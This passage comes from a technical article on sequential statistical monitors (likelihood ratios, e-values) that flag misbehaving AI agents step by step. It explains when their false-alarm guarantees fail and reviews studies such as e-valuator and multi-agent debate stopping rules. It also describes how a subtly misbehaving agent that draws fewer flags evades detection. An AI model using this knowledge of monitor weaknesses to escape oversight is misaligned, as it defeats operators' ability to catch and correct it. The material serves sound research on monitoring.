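Because the evidence overshoots the threshold, the false-alarm rate may still happen to stay within 5% when the flag rate is just above 2%. At flag rates of about 2.4% or more, even the lower limit on the false-alarm rate exceeds 5%.

An error of this size is easy to make. A designer who counts 20 flags in 1,000 acceptable steps estimates the flag rate as 2%, but a judge whose true rate is 3% would produce 20 or fewer flags about one time in thirty.

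The table also applies to misbehaving agents. If an agent misbehaves subtly and draws flags on 3% of its steps instead of the expected 6%, the monitor catches it in only 24% to 35% of runs, however long they last.

Most of these alarms come late. At a real rate of 3%, runs that raise a false alarm do so after roughly 400 steps on average, and at 4% the average is between 760 and 1,040 steps. A trial on runs of 50 steps would therefore miss most of the false alarms.

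### Raising the threshold or correcting the null

Lowering α without changing the null helps less than it appears to, because the limit on the false-alarm rate is α^h rather than α. At a real flag rate of 3%, lowering α from 5% to 1% only reduces the limit from 35% to 20%. At flag rates above 3.65%, lowering α does not reduce the eventual false-alarm rate. At 4%, the same change from 5% to 1% raises the lower bound on the average time to an alarm from 760 steps to 1,170.

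Restoring the 5% false-alarm limit at a real rate of 3% would require raising the threshold from 20 to about 5,600 (20 to the power 1/h). The monitor would need at least 322 steps on average to detect an agent with a 6% flag rate, compared with 112 at the original threshold. If the designer instead puts the correct 3% into the null and keeps the threshold at 20, detection takes at least 248 steps on average. Both repairs require the designer to know the real rate, but correcting the null delays detection less.

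### Evidence counted more than once

A likelihood ratio can also be wrong when both flag rates are right. Suppose the monitor takes scores from two judges that are copies of the same model and always agree. If it multiplies their likelihood ratios as though they were independent, it counts every score twice. The running score is then Λ², where Λ is the correct likelihood ratio, so it reaches 1/α when Λ is only √(1/α).

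With k copies the monitor raises the alarm once

Λ^k ≥ 1/α, or equivalently Λ ≥ (1/α)^(1/k).

Ville's inequality still holds for Λ, so the limit on the false-alarm rate becomes α^(1/k). A 5% limit becomes 22% for k = 2, 37% for k = 3 and 55% for k = 5.

In the running example, double counting (k = 2) lowers the effective threshold from 20 to 4.47, so two flags within the first 18 steps trigger an alarm. The ten-step run that first illustrated the monitor, with flags at steps 4, 7 and 10, would end at step 7. With k = 3, the effective threshold is 2.71, and a single flag in the first three steps triggers an alarm. Allowing for overshoot, the real false-alarm rate is between 7% and 22% for k = 2 and between 12% and 37% for k = 3.

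A judge that overstates its log-odds has the same effect without any duplication. If the correct odds from a score are 3 to 1 and the judge reports 9 to 1, it has doubled the logarithm of the odds. If it does this for every score, then k = 2. The drift under the null is then twice as negative, so a typical acceptable run looks even more harmless.

The power h measures both kinds of error on the same scale. Counting evidence k times gives h = 1/k, since raising Λ^k to the power 1/k recovers the valid evidence. If the actual flag rate is 3% but the null assumes 2%, then h ≈ 0.347, which loosens the limit on the false-alarm rate as much as counting every score 2.9 times.

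If the log evidence is overstated by a uniform factor k and the designer knows k, dividing it by k corrects the error exactly. The overstatement is harder to work out when the scores are correlated but not identical.

### Limits for runs of a known length

The power h requires full knowledge of the real distribution. A cruder limit needs only a ceiling on the average multiplier. Suppose that, whatever has happened so far, the next multiplier averages at most 1 + η. Divide the evidence after n steps by (1 + η)^n. The result is a test supermartingale. If the evidence reaches 1/α by step n, the divided score must have reached at least 1/(α(1 + η)^n), so Ville's inequality gives

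P(alarm by step n) ≤ α(1 + η)^n.

This limit holds without assuming independence. At a real flag rate of 3%, η is about 0.02 and the limit doubles every 34 steps. It starts close to the nominal 5% but exceeds 100% after 149 steps, when it no longer constrains the false-alarm rate.

Grünwald, Henzi and Lardy (2023), in *Anytime-Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X*, prove a different limit, which is α plus the total variation distance between the assumed and real distributions of the first n steps. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event, and "the monitor raises an alarm by step n" is one such event. The table applies both limits to a flag rate of 3% when the null assumes 2%.

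| Steps | α(1 + η)^n | α + total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.1% | 13% |
| 50 | 14% | 23% |
| 100 | 38% | 31% |
| 200 | no limit | 40% |

The multiplicative limit is tighter for short runs, and the additive one for runs of around 100 steps. For very long runs both become useless, because the total variation distance approaches 1 as the two distributions become easy to tell apart. The 35% limit from the power h holds for any number of steps.

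Reyero-Lobo, Meziu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models*, consider total variation limits too pessimistic in practice, because they allow for the worst possible test statistic. Their own limit lets the excess η vary from step to step. The false-alarm limit over N steps is then about

α × exp(η₁ + η₂ + … + η_N),

plus the probability that the assumed ceilings on the excesses fail. What matters is whether the sum of the excesses stays finite.

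Their application tests whether one input to a prediction model carries information that the other inputs lack. The test compares the model's error on the real input with its error on a simulated replacement drawn from an estimated distribution. The excess at each step is proportional to the error in the estimated distribution multiplied by the degree to which the model still relies on an irrelevant input. Both shrink as data accumulate. In a linear example with normally distributed data, this product falls like 1/n², whereas the error from earlier methods falls like 1/√n. The sum of 1/n² never exceeds 1.65, so the false-alarm limit stays finite for an endless run, while the sum of 1/√n grows without bound.

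A monitor with a fixed null does not improve in this way. If the null rate is 2% and the real rate stays at 3%, every step adds the same excess, and the multiplicative bound keeps getting looser as the agent runs.

### The direction of an error and the tails of the scores

A natural hope is that a null close to the truth gives a false-alarm rate close to α. Choi shows that closeness alone is not enough to preserve the limit. The original limit survives for every real distribution q that satisfies

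Σ q(x) × p₁(x)/p₀(x) ≤ 1,

which says that the average multiplier is at most 1. This inequality divides the set of all distributions with a flat boundary, and the null itself lies on that boundary. A distribution on the safe side can be far from the null and do no harm, while one on the other side can be very close and still break the proof. In the running example, a real flag rate of 0.1% is safe and a rate of 2.1% is not.

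With only two possible scores, the safe side contains every agent that draws flags on at most 2% of its steps. It is harder to recognise when the judge has more levels. Suppose the judge scores each step as clean, odd or flagged. The null gives these scores probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, and the alternative gives them 80%, 14% and 6%, so the multipliers are 0.89, 1.75 and 3. An acceptable agent might have scores that are 86% clean, 13% odd and 1% flagged. It draws half as many flags as the null allows, but its extra odd scores raise its average multiplier to 1.022, which is above 1, so the limit fails.

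Rare scores with large multipliers are especially dangerous. Suppose a monitor looks for a single command pattern that occurs once in 100,000 steps under the null and once in 100 under the alternative. Each occurrence multiplies the evidence by 1,000, and each step without one multiplies it by about 0.99. If an acceptable agent actually uses the pattern once in 1,000 steps, the log evidence still has a negative drift of −0.003 per step. But one occurrence in the first 390 steps carries the evidence past 20, which happens in 32% of acceptable runs. If the null were right, it would happen in only 0.4%.

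Learning the frequency of such a score directly takes a great deal of data, so the designer may instead fit a curve to the common scores and estimate the frequency from its tail. A small error in the width of the curve then causes a large error in the estimated frequency. If the distribution is normal and the real variance is twice the assumed variance, values more than four assumed standard deviations from the mean are about 74 times as common as the model predicts.

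Choi (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections*, measured the effect of this error on a complete sequential test. A regression model, trained on 50 examples, predicted a normal distribution for each new outcome, and the null was that outcomes follow these predictions. The alternative was a label shift, meaning that the mix of outcomes had changed in a way specified beforehand. In each simulation the outcomes had the predicted mean but not always the predicted variance. With α at 5%, the false-alarm rates were:

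| Real variance divided by assumed variance | Type I error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% |
| 2 | 36.45% |
| 4 | 90.65% |

None of these simulations contained a label shift. The alternative predicted a wider spread of outcomes than the null, so the test counted the unexpected spread as evidence for a shift. When the assumed variance was too large instead of too small, the test became conservative. The running example is one-sided in the same way, since only flag rates above 2% cause harm. The simulations used a regression model rather than an agent, but a monitor that fits a normal curve to a judge's scores relies on the same assumption about variance.

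Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas give a general measure of this sensitivity for tests with a fixed number of observations. The error probability of such a test normally shrinks exponentially, roughly as e^(−nE) after n observations, where E is called the error exponent. They calculate the worst exponent that can result when the real distribution is within a small divergence ρ of the assumed one. It is lower than E by an amount proportional to √ρ. The loss therefore grows fastest when ρ is near zero, and reducing ρ to a quarter of its value only halves the loss.

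They also compare a wrong model with an adversary who alters the data before they reach the test, again with a fixed limit on the divergence. For the same limit, the wrong model harms the test at least as much. In an example with assumed rates of 10% and 80%, the adversary would need a limit about a third larger to lower the false-alarm exponent as much as the wrong model does.

### Why an error in the alternative costs only power

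The designer of a monitor has to guess how a misbehaving agent scores, and the guess is likely to be wrong. This error does not affect the false-alarm limit. The proof of that limit requires a correct null, because otherwise p₀ does not cancel, but it uses the alternative p₁ only through its sum, which is 1 for any probability distribution.

A wrong alternative makes the likelihood ratio grow more slowly. For a misbehaving agent, the growth rate is the divergence of the agent's real scores from the null, minus their divergence from the assumed alternative. Grünwald and colleagues prove that, in their setting too, a wrong alternative lowers the growth rate by at most this second divergence.

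Suppose a misbehaving agent draws flags on 6% of its steps, but the designer expects 3%. The growth rate falls from 0.027 to 0.015, and the average wait for an alarm rises from at least 112 steps to at least 204. Expecting too much misbehaviour can be worse. If the designer assumes a flag rate of 20%, each flag multiplies the evidence by 10 and each clean step multiplies it by 0.82. A 6% flag rate is too low to offset the clean steps, so the drift is −0.053 per step. Only 27% to 48% of misbehaving runs set off the alarm, whereas all of them eventually would under the correct alternative. In both cases, the false-alarm rate stays at or below 5%.

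In a similar case, *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) generates data with a success rate of 55% and tests them with an alternative of 80%, so the evidence has no power to reject the null even though the null is false. Against a null of 50%, for instance, the logarithm of the evidence would fall by about 0.15 per observation.

Averaging the evidence over a range of alternatives reduces dependence on a single guess, but the designer must still choose how to weight them. Shim tested such a method with weights that did not match the real effects. The Type I error rate stayed within its limit and seemed to fall as the mismatch grew, but poorly chosen weights reduced power.

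Choi's label-shift simulations tested errors in both the alternative and the null. When the assumed size of the shift was wrong by up to one standard deviation of the original outcomes, the test lost power, especially if the shift was underestimated. The average log evidence after 50 observations was still positive for every error in shift size tested. Using the wrong variance, which was an error in the null, raised the false-alarm rate from 3.2% to over 90%.

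This protection requires the designer to choose the alternative for each step before seeing that step's score. Otherwise the designer could always pick the alternative that best fits the latest score, and the average multiplier would exceed 1. The designer may still learn the alternative from earlier steps, as Grünwald and colleagues do by updating their estimate after every observation. If the estimate converges to the truth, the growth rate approaches the best possible one.

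The second condition applies when the null is composite. The cancellation works for p₀, the distribution in the denominator, but the rest of the null has to be checked separately. For the null "2% or less", any alternative above 2% is safe. If the designer chose 1% instead, clean steps would count as evidence against the null, and an acceptable agent that was never flagged would eventually set off the alarm.

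### Delay without a warning

Mismatch can also remove the main advantage of a sequential test, its speed. *Fading Boundaries* (Fauß and Poor, 2020) illustrates this with two coins, one that lands heads 80% of the time and one that lands heads 20% of the time. It compares Wald's test, which stops at either of two boundaries, with a test that uses a fixed number of tosses and has about the same error rates. When the coin is one of the two expected ones, Wald's test needs about a third as many tosses on average.

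If the coin is actually fair, neither hypothesis is true and neither test can give a meaningful answer. Wald's test now takes about four tosses more on average than the fixed test, and about 5% of its runs need more than 65 tosses. Fauß and Poor say the increase can be much larger for other distributions. They warn that a system may work well under normal conditions but become unresponsive under abnormal ones, which is fatal if the abnormality is a fault that needs quick action.

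A sequential test gives little sign that its likelihood ratio is wrong. In a test with a fixed sample size, the margin by which the final statistic clears the threshold indicates how far to trust the decision. A sequential test stops as soon as it crosses a boundary, so its final statistic is always close to that boundary. The only remaining clue is the number of observations, which Fauß and Poor consider much less informative than a p-value. The usual remedy, which Wald himself proposed, is to end the test after a maximum number of observations, but this only limits the delay and does not reveal the mismatch.

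With a single boundary, too, the evidence at an alarm doesn't show whether the hypotheses are wrong. In the running example, it is always between 20 and 60, whether the agent's real flag rate is 2%, 4% or 6%. But if an alarm comes after 1,000 steps with 40 flags, an operator who also checks the flag count will see that neither hypothesis describes the agent, because the null predicts about 20 flags and the alternative about 60, and 40 would be surprising under either.

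## Likelihood ratios built from verifier and judge scores

The judge in the running example is unusually simple because two flag rates are enough to write down its likelihood ratio. A real judge may return any probability between 0 and 1, and it often rereads the whole run after each action, so its scores depend on one another. Nobody knows the exact distribution of such scores under either hypothesis, so designers use a heuristic likelihood ratio in the monitor, a substitute without proof that it satisfies Ville's inequality.

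Designers usually get the likelihood ratio in one of three ways. They take the odds a judge states, train a classifier on good and bad runs and convert its output, or assume the scores follow a standard distribution and fit it separately to good and bad runs.

### What a judge's stated odds contain

Suppose a judge reads part of a run and reports an 80% chance that the agent is misbehaving, which is odds of 4 to 1. Bayes' rule splits these odds into two factors:

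P(bad | scores) / P(good | scores) = P(bad) / P(good) × p(scores | bad) / p(scores | good).

The left side is the posterior odds, which the judge states. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, which reflect how common misbehaviour is. Ville's inequality applies only to the last factor, the likelihood ratio.

If the judge looks at each step separately and the monitor multiplies the stated odds, the result after t steps is

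(prior odds)^t × Λₜ,

so the monitor counts the prior once per step when it should not count it at all. The damage depends on the base rate. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested monitors on a set of maths problems of which one small model, Mistral-7B, solved 26% and another, Claude Haiku 4.5, solved 90%. They did not multiply odds in this way, but their success rates show what would happen. The prior odds of a wrong answer are 74/26 ≈ 2.85 for Mistral. Three completely uninformative steps would bring the product to 2.85³ ≈ 23, so a monitor with a threshold of 20 would flag every Mistral run at step 3. For Claude the prior odds are 1 to 9. Each step would need a likelihood ratio of 9 just to keep the product level, and the monitor would miss almost every failure.

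Rereading adds a second error. If the judge reads the whole history each time, its odds after step t already include the evidence from every earlier step. Write r₁, r₂, … for the correct multipliers and assume even prior odds, so that the prior drops out. Multiplying the stated odds then gives

r₁^t × r₂^(t−1) × … × rₜ,

which counts the first step t times. In the running example, a flag at step 1 followed by two clean steps gives odds of 3, 2.88 and 2.76. The correct evidence is 2.76, but the product is 23.8, and the monitor raises an alarm. In fact, a single flag anywhere in the first 11 steps eventually triggers an alarm, even if every later step is clean. That happens in about 20% of acceptable runs, four times the promised limit.

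The monitor can fix both errors by dividing the latest odds by the prior odds once and ignoring the earlier odds. Equivalently, it can multiply its evidence at each step by the new odds divided by the previous odds. *Sequential Density Ratio Estimation for Simultaneous Optimization of Speed and Accuracy* (Ebihara, Miyagawa and colleagues, 2020) uses a version of this for video classifiers that see only a sliding window. Neighbouring windows of N + 1 scores overlap in N scores. If each score depends on at most the N scores just before it, the log-likelihood ratio is the sum of the log odds from every window, minus the sum of the log odds from every overlap, minus the log prior odds.

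The same correction applies to a classifier that takes the history and the new step together. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang et al., 2026) explains that the classifier's odds give the joint ratio for the history and the step. To get the ratio for the new step alone, the designer must divide by the ratio for the history.

The repair is harder with a language model as judge because its prior is implicit. Prompts for a probability of success rarely include a base rate, and the implicit one may vary by task. If the designer's estimate of the prior odds is off by a factor of two, so is the evidence, which can double the false-alarm limit. Making this error once is much less harmful than repeating it at every step.

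Calibrating the judge doesn't guarantee control of the false-alarm rate either. A judge is calibrated if, among runs to which it gives a 30% chance of success, 30% succeed, and likewise for every other score. Sadhuka and colleagues construct a calibrated judge that gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the remaining 1% a 50% chance. An operator who wants a false-alarm rate of 1%, meaning that 1% of successful runs are flagged, might flag every run whose chance of success is at most 1%. But the low-scoring group is so large that it contains about half of the successful runs, and this rule flags them all. The rule limits only the share of alarms that are false.

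### E-valuator's separate classifier for each step

E-valuator, the monitor that Sadhuka and colleagues released in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, handles the prior and the history correctly. It tests the null already described, that a run's scores come from the distribution for runs with a correct final output, against the distribution for runs with an incorrect one. The ideal evidence after step t is

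Mₜ = p(S₁, …, Sₜ | incorrect) / p(S₁, …, Sₜ | correct).

This is a ratio for the whole score sequence, so it allows any dependence between scores. If the designer knew both distributions exactly, Mₜ would be a test martingale and a threshold of 1/α would be valid.

Since the distributions are unknown, e-valuator estimates Mₜ from labelled runs. For each step t, it trains a separate classifier gₜ that takes the first t scores and predicts the probability of a correct final output. Write π for the share of labelled runs that end correctly. The estimate is

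M̂ₜ = (1 − gₜ)/gₜ × π/(1 − π).

The first factor is the posterior odds of failure, and the second removes the prior odds. Suppose 60% of the labelled runs succeed. If the classifier for step 3 gives the current run a 20% chance of success, the evidence is 4 × 1.5 = 6. If the classifier for step 4 then gives it a 10% chance, the evidence becomes 9 × 1.5 = 13.5. The new value replaces the old one, so evidence from earlier steps is not counted twice.

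A run's length also affects the evidence. E-valuator trains the classifier for step t only on runs that last at least t steps, but it calculates π from all runs. If 80% of failing runs reach step 6 and only 40% of successful runs do, a run that reaches step 6 gets a ratio of 2 even if its scores carry no information. This is legitimate evidence as long as new tasks resemble the old ones. On harder tasks that take longer, the same effect would make acceptable runs look like failures.

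### Why the estimated ratio need not be a martingale

For the estimates to form a martingale, the average of M̂₄ over successful runs with the same first three scores must equal M̂₃. Training does not enforce this, because e-valuator fits the classifiers for steps 3 and 4 separately. Suppose the exact ratio is 6 after step 3 and then, in successful runs, falls to 2 with probability ⅔ or rises to 14 with probability ⅓. Its average is still 6. If the classifier for step 4 turns these values into 3 and 18, the average is 8, so the evidence rises by a third on average in successful runs.

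How much this raises the false-alarm rate depends on the largest overestimate. If M̂ₜ is never more than c times the exact ratio, it can reach 1/α only when the exact ratio is at least 1/(cα), so Ville's inequality limits false alarms to cα. Overestimating by up to a factor of two can therefore raise a 5% limit to 10%. This limit does not grow with the length of the run. That is an advantage over multiplying separately estimated steps, where the errors add up on the log scale, as Chen and colleagues point out.

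The rule against fitting the alternative to the latest score applies here too. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* simulates a ratio that breaks this rule by using the success rate that best fits all the data so far in its numerator. This inflates the ratio, relative to a proper likelihood ratio, by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of observations and reaches about 14 after 200. Under a true null, such a ratio will eventually cross any fixed threshold and raise a false alarm if monitoring never stops.

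### False alarms and power in e-valuator's tests

Sadhuka and colleagues tested e-valuator on six datasets with three agents. Two of the agents, Aviary and OctoTools, call tools such as a search engine, and the third was the language model Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning step by step. The datasets contain maths problems (GSM8K, MATH and AIME) and questions about general, medical and academic knowledge (HotpotQA, MedQA and MMLU-Pro), so the tests concern correctness rather than harm. Claude Haiku 3.5 judged the tool-calling agents. After each tool call, it reread the list of calls and gave a probability of success. Sonnet's judge was a process reward model, which is trained to rate individual reasoning steps. In each of 50 random splits, the researchers used 20% of the runs for calibration and the rest for testing.

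On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several sources, the results at α = 0.4 were:

| Monitor | False-alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier: flag if the stated chance of success falls below α | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Estimated ratio with a randomized Ville threshold | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| Estimated ratio with a calibrated threshold (e-valuator) | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Raw verifier with a calibrated threshold | 0.12 | 0.36 |

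The randomized Ville threshold requires the evidence to be a martingale, while the calibrated thresholds, which come from a separate set of successful runs, do not. The randomized threshold is 1/α at every step except the last, where the monitor multiplies it by a random number between 0 and 1 to allow some extra alarms. With an exact ratio, these extra alarms bring the false-alarm rate close to its limit, which leaves little room for estimation error. The randomized threshold exceeded that limit by only one percentage point on HotpotQA, but it also exceeded it on MATH, MMLU-Pro and AIME. Sadhuka and colleagues think errors in the estimated ratios are the likely cause.

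The methods in the table have different false-alarm rates, so their power is not directly comparable. The raw verifier with a calibrated threshold had a false-alarm rate less than a third of the 0.4 allowed, which partly explains its low power. Randomly flagging 22% of the runs it did not flag would raise that rate to 0.31 but would raise its power only to 0.50, well below e-valuator's 0.78. The estimated ratio therefore extracts more information from the same scores.

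It does so with a weak judge, which on HotpotQA ranked a successful run above a failing one in only about 65% of random pairs. A limit of 40% is also very loose. It may suit an operator who wants to save computation by abandoning doubtful runs early, but few operators would accept a monitor that interrupts up to 40% of good runs.

### When the 1/α threshold broke its limit

Schirmer and colleagues tested e-valuator at stricter false-alarm limits, using both its calibrated threshold and the ordinary threshold of 1/α, which relies directly on Ville's inequality. A process reward model scored each step of the solutions to the MATH problems. On Mistral's solutions, the false-alarm rate with the 1/α threshold exceeded the limit at α = 0.05 and α = 0.1, while the rate with the calibrated threshold stayed within it. Both versions stayed within the limit on Claude's solutions and on two datasets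 of harmful conversations.

Base rates may explain why Mistral was the exception, although Schirmer and colleagues do not test this. With α = 0.05, the evidence must reach 20. The table gives the probability of success that the classifier must output for the estimated ratio to be 10 or 20.

| Model | Runs that succeed | Chance of success at a ratio of 10 | Chance of success at a ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
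| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% | 47% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B | 26% | 3.4% | 1.7% |

To double a ratio of 10, the classifier would have to be wrong by 16 percentage points for Claude but by less than two points for Mistral, in a region where the training data contain hardly any successful runs. Looser limits require less extreme probabilities, which is consistent with only the two strict limits failing.

The uncalibrated version had the highest power at strict limits, but partly because it exceeded them. Schirmer and colleagues found that a much simpler monitor, which flags a run when the raw score falls below one calibrated threshold, had similar power to the calibrated e-valuator on the maths problems and flagged failures earlier. Sadhuka and colleagues had found that e-valuator was faster. On HotpotQA at α = 0.4, it stopped failing runs after 3.2 steps on average, compared with 4.3 for raw scores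 with a calibrated threshold. The two comparisons used different data and judges. Schirmer and colleagues also averaged each monitor's delay over only the failures it caught, so a monitor looks slower if it catches additional difficult cases late.

In either case, the proof that the likelihood ratio is the best possible evidence applies only to the exact ratio. Reyero-Lobo and colleagues separate the loss of growth rate into the parts caused by testing a wider null than necessary, restricting the search to a convenient class of formulas, and estimating the best formula in that class from data. They show that a test of a wider null can beat an estimate of the theoretically optimal test, because the formula for the wider null is easier to learn. A simple threshold on raw scores may have the same advantage when labelled runs are scarce.

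### Restoring the guarantee with fresh samples

Calibrating the threshold is one way to cope with an inexact ratio. Another is to turn the ratio itself into a valid e-value. Cortinovis, Battaglia and Caron (2026), in *SLICE*, warn that replacing an exact ratio with a neural network's estimate generally destroys the martingale property. Their method restores it by comparing each observation with fresh samples from the null. Let T be any positive score that the designer chooses before seeing the observation Y, and let Y₁, …, Y_K be K new samples from the null. The multiplier is

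(K + 1) × T(Y) / [T(Y) + T(Y₁) + … + T(Y_K)].

If the null is true, Y and the K samples are interchangeable, so each has the same expected share of the total score, 1/(K + 1). The multiplier therefore averages exactly 1 however inaccurate T is, so a poor T only reduces the test's power.

Using few samples also reduces power. When T is the exact likelihood ratio, using K samples per step lowers the growth rate by at most log(1 + χ²/(K + 1)), where χ² measures the distance between the hypotheses. In the running example, χ² is 0.082 and the growth rate is 0.027, so nine samples per step could lower the growth rate by up to 30%, and 99 samples by up to 3%.

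Cortinovis and colleagues used the method to audit which language model was answering requests to an online service, where the auditor can query the approved model again. This is harder with an agent because its next action depends on everything it has done so far. The operator would have to restart a trusted agent from a copy of the same situation many times at each step, and the samples would represent only that trusted agent, not every acceptable way to do the task.

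### An assumed distribution for stopping debates

A designer with few labelled runs may prefer to assume a standard shape for the score distribution, which leaves only a few parameters to fit. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) takes this approach to limit computation, not for safety. In a multi-agent debate, several language models answer a question, criticise one another's answers and try again. After each round, a judge scores their agreement from 0 to 1, and Wald's test with two boundaries determines whether to run another round. The null is that the models have not converged yet, so a Type I error means stopping too early and perhaps accepting a worse answer. Every debate ends after at most eight rounds.

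Morandi assumes that scores follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters. In the main simulation, the null is Beta(3.5, 6), with a mean of 0.37, and the alternative is Beta(6, 3), with a mean of 0.67. The log-likelihood ratio for a score s is then about

−0.58 + 2.5 × log s − 3 × log(1 − s).

With both error limits at 5%, the boundaries are at ±2.94. A single score of 0.85 contributes 4.71 and ends the debate at once. The simulated debates needed 2.4 rounds on average, compared with five in Morandi's fixed schedule. But Morandi chose these Beta parameters so that the simulation would reach a planned number of rounds, and did not derive them from real debates.

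### Correlated scores

Morandi's test multiplies the ratios as though the scores were independent, but they are dependent because the models in round 2 have read one another's answers from round 1. Dependence alone does not invalidate Wald's test. As Ebihara and colleagues note, Wald needed independence only to ensure that the test ends and to simplify calculating the ratio. The error limits fail when the monitor ignores the dependence and counts old evidence again, as it did with the duplicate judges.

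Morandi simulated scores with the assumed Beta distributions and increasing correlation between neighbouring rounds. At a nominal limit of 5%, the Type I error rate rose from 1.5% to 6.5%. It ended only slightly above the limit because the test was conservative to begin with. Each score provides so much evidence that the total usually overshoots its boundary by a wide margin, and the cap leaves little time for errors to build up.

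A monitor that collects weak evidence over hundreds of steps has neither protection. Suppose its scores are normally distributed with the correct mean and variance, but neighbouring scores have correlation ρ, which decays geometrically with distance. Over a long run, this correlation multiplies the variance of the log evidence by (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). The effect is the same as counting every score that many times, so the earlier limit of α^(1/k) for evidence counted k times gives a false-alarm rate of about α^((1−ρ)/(1+ρ)).

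| Correlation between neighbouring scores | Morandi's simulation, at most 8 rounds | Many weak scores, endless run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 2.6% | 14% |
| 0.41 | 4.4% | 29% |
| 0.6 | 6.5% | 47% |

Morandi considers correlations between 0.2 and 0.5 plausible for real debates. A judge that scores agents could easily produce similar correlations, for instance if an odd-looking but harmless file stays in the history and lowers every later score.

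### Two tests with real models

Morandi also ran the rule on real debates between GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. The questions came from GSM8K and from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. For these tests, he fitted the null to debates that ended with a wrong answer and the alternative to debates that ended with a right one.

On MMLU, the judge's scores gave almost no information about whether a debate had ended correctly. The fitted mean was 0.95 for debates that ended wrongly and 0.93 for those that ended correctly, because the models agreed confidently in both cases. The divergence between the two fitted distributions was close to zero, so the evidence barely changed from round to round and 99.5% of the items reached the eight-round cap. The rule used 32 model calls per item, compared with 15 for a fixed five-round debate,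 and accuracy was practically the same (94.2% and 93.8%).

On GSM8K, the rule stopped 98% of debates after one round and used about four calls per item instead of 15. Accuracy was 97% instead of 99%, a difference that could be chance. The fitted curves are much less trustworthy than these results suggest, because Morandi fitted them to only 40 items per dataset. If 99% of debates end correctly, 40 items include on average fewer than one wrong debate from which to learn the null.

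On one item, all three models gave the same correct answer, the judge returned a score of 1, and the log-likelihood ratio was 266.7, about 90 times the boundary. The fitted null has zero density at a score of exactly 1, so the true ratio would be infinite. The program avoids this by moving the score slightly below 1, but the result depends heavily on the size of that shift. A shift one-tenth as large would add about 49 to the log ratio. With curves like these, the test in practice stops when the judge returns a score near 1, and the nominal 5% level is a poor guide to how often that is a mistake.

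Morandi argues that Wald's test remains a "useful approximation" when scores are correlated, though not a strict bound. That is reasonable for deciding when to stop a debate, because a mistake leads to some extra calls or an occasional wrong answer, and the operator can measure both. He also varied all the Beta parameters by up to 25% in simulations and found little loss of accuracy, although he acknowledges that the real MMLU curves lay far outside this range. The argument does not carry over to a monitor with a guaranteed false-alarm limit, because the simulated error rates depend on short debates, strong scores and correctly specified Beta curves.

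An uninformative judge is also harder to notice in a safety monitor. Under Morandi's rule, the problem was visible because almost every debate ran to the cap. With the same judge, a monitor that stops only to raise an alarm would keep running without one, just as it does when the agent behaves well. Comparing the fitted curves before deployment, as Morandi recommends, can expose such a judge, but only if the calibration set contains enough bad runs to fit the second curve.

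## Tests that hold for every distribution in a composite null

A designer with too few labelled runs to fit a score distribution may still be able to state a limit, for example, that the judge flags an acceptable agent on at most 3% of its steps. This limit defines a composite null, so the expected evidence must be at most 1 under every rate from zero to 3%, including rates not seen in any past run.

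### A limit on the flag rate

In the running example, a single likelihood ratio is enough. The designer tests the misbehaving agent's 6% rate against 3%, the highest rate in the null. Each flag then multiplies the evidence by 0.06/0.03 = 2, and each clean step multiplies it by 0.94/0.97 ≈ 0.969. If the next step is flagged with probability r, the average multiplier is 1 + 1.03 × (r − 0.03). This is at most 1 for every rate in the null, as it was for the earlier null "2% or less", so the evidence is a test supermartingale.

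The calculation is done one step at a time, so r may change between steps and depend on everything that has happened so far. Flags need not be independent. For example, an agent might be flagged on 3% of its steps while debugging and 0.5% while writing documentation, in any order. The proof requires only that the probability of a flag on the next step, given the whole history, never exceeds 3%.

A low overall flag rate does not ensure this. Suppose the judge flags 2% of an acceptable agent's steps, but each flag is followed by another with probability 50%, perhaps because the judge flags the same odd file twice. The flags cluster, and each cluster multiplies the evidence several times in a row. The real false-alarm rate is then between 7% and 11%, although the overall flag rate is well below 3%. The designer can fix this by leaving the evidence unchanged on any step that follows a flag. A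 null about the average rate over a run needs a different test, such as Podkopaev and Ramdas's confidence bounds.

Including more flag rates in the null slows detection. The table gives the average wait for an alarm at α = 5% when an agent's flag rate is 6%.

| Null: flag rate at most | Effect of a flag | Growth rate | Average steps to an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | × 3 | 0.027 | at least 112 |
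| 3% | × 2 | 0.012 | at least 248 |
| 4% | × 1.5 | 0.0045 | at least 660 |
| 5% | × 1.2 | 0.0010 | at least 3,020 |

This drawback remains even if the acceptable agent's real rate is 2%. With a null of "at most 3%", such an agent sets off a false alarm in less than 0.3% of runs, although the operator was willing to accept 5%.

When α is small, the best possible test needs about log(1/α)/D steps, where D is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the misbehaving agent's distribution to any distribution in the null. In *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs*, Saha and Ramdas (2026) construct a test that matches this speed for small α without knowing how the agent misbehaves. Their null lets the probability of every event differ from a reference value by up to a fixed amount, so a flag rate could lie anywhere between 1% and 3%, for example. Having to learn the alternative lowers the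 log evidence after n steps by at most log C(n + d − 1, d − 1), where d is the number of possible scores and C counts combinations. For two scores this is log(n + 1). If the agent's true flag rate is 6%, the expected log evidence is guaranteed to pass log 20 only after about 800 steps, compared with 248 for a designer who guessed the 6% correctly.

### Why a fitted null fails and universal inference works

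The 3% rate can represent the whole null because it makes flags, and therefore increases in the evidence, as likely as the null permits. Many nulls have no single distribution that does this. With the three-level judge, for example, acceptable agents might do two kinds of work.

| | Clean | Odd | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Security work | 76% | 22% | 2% |
| Misbehaviour | 80% | 14% | 6% |

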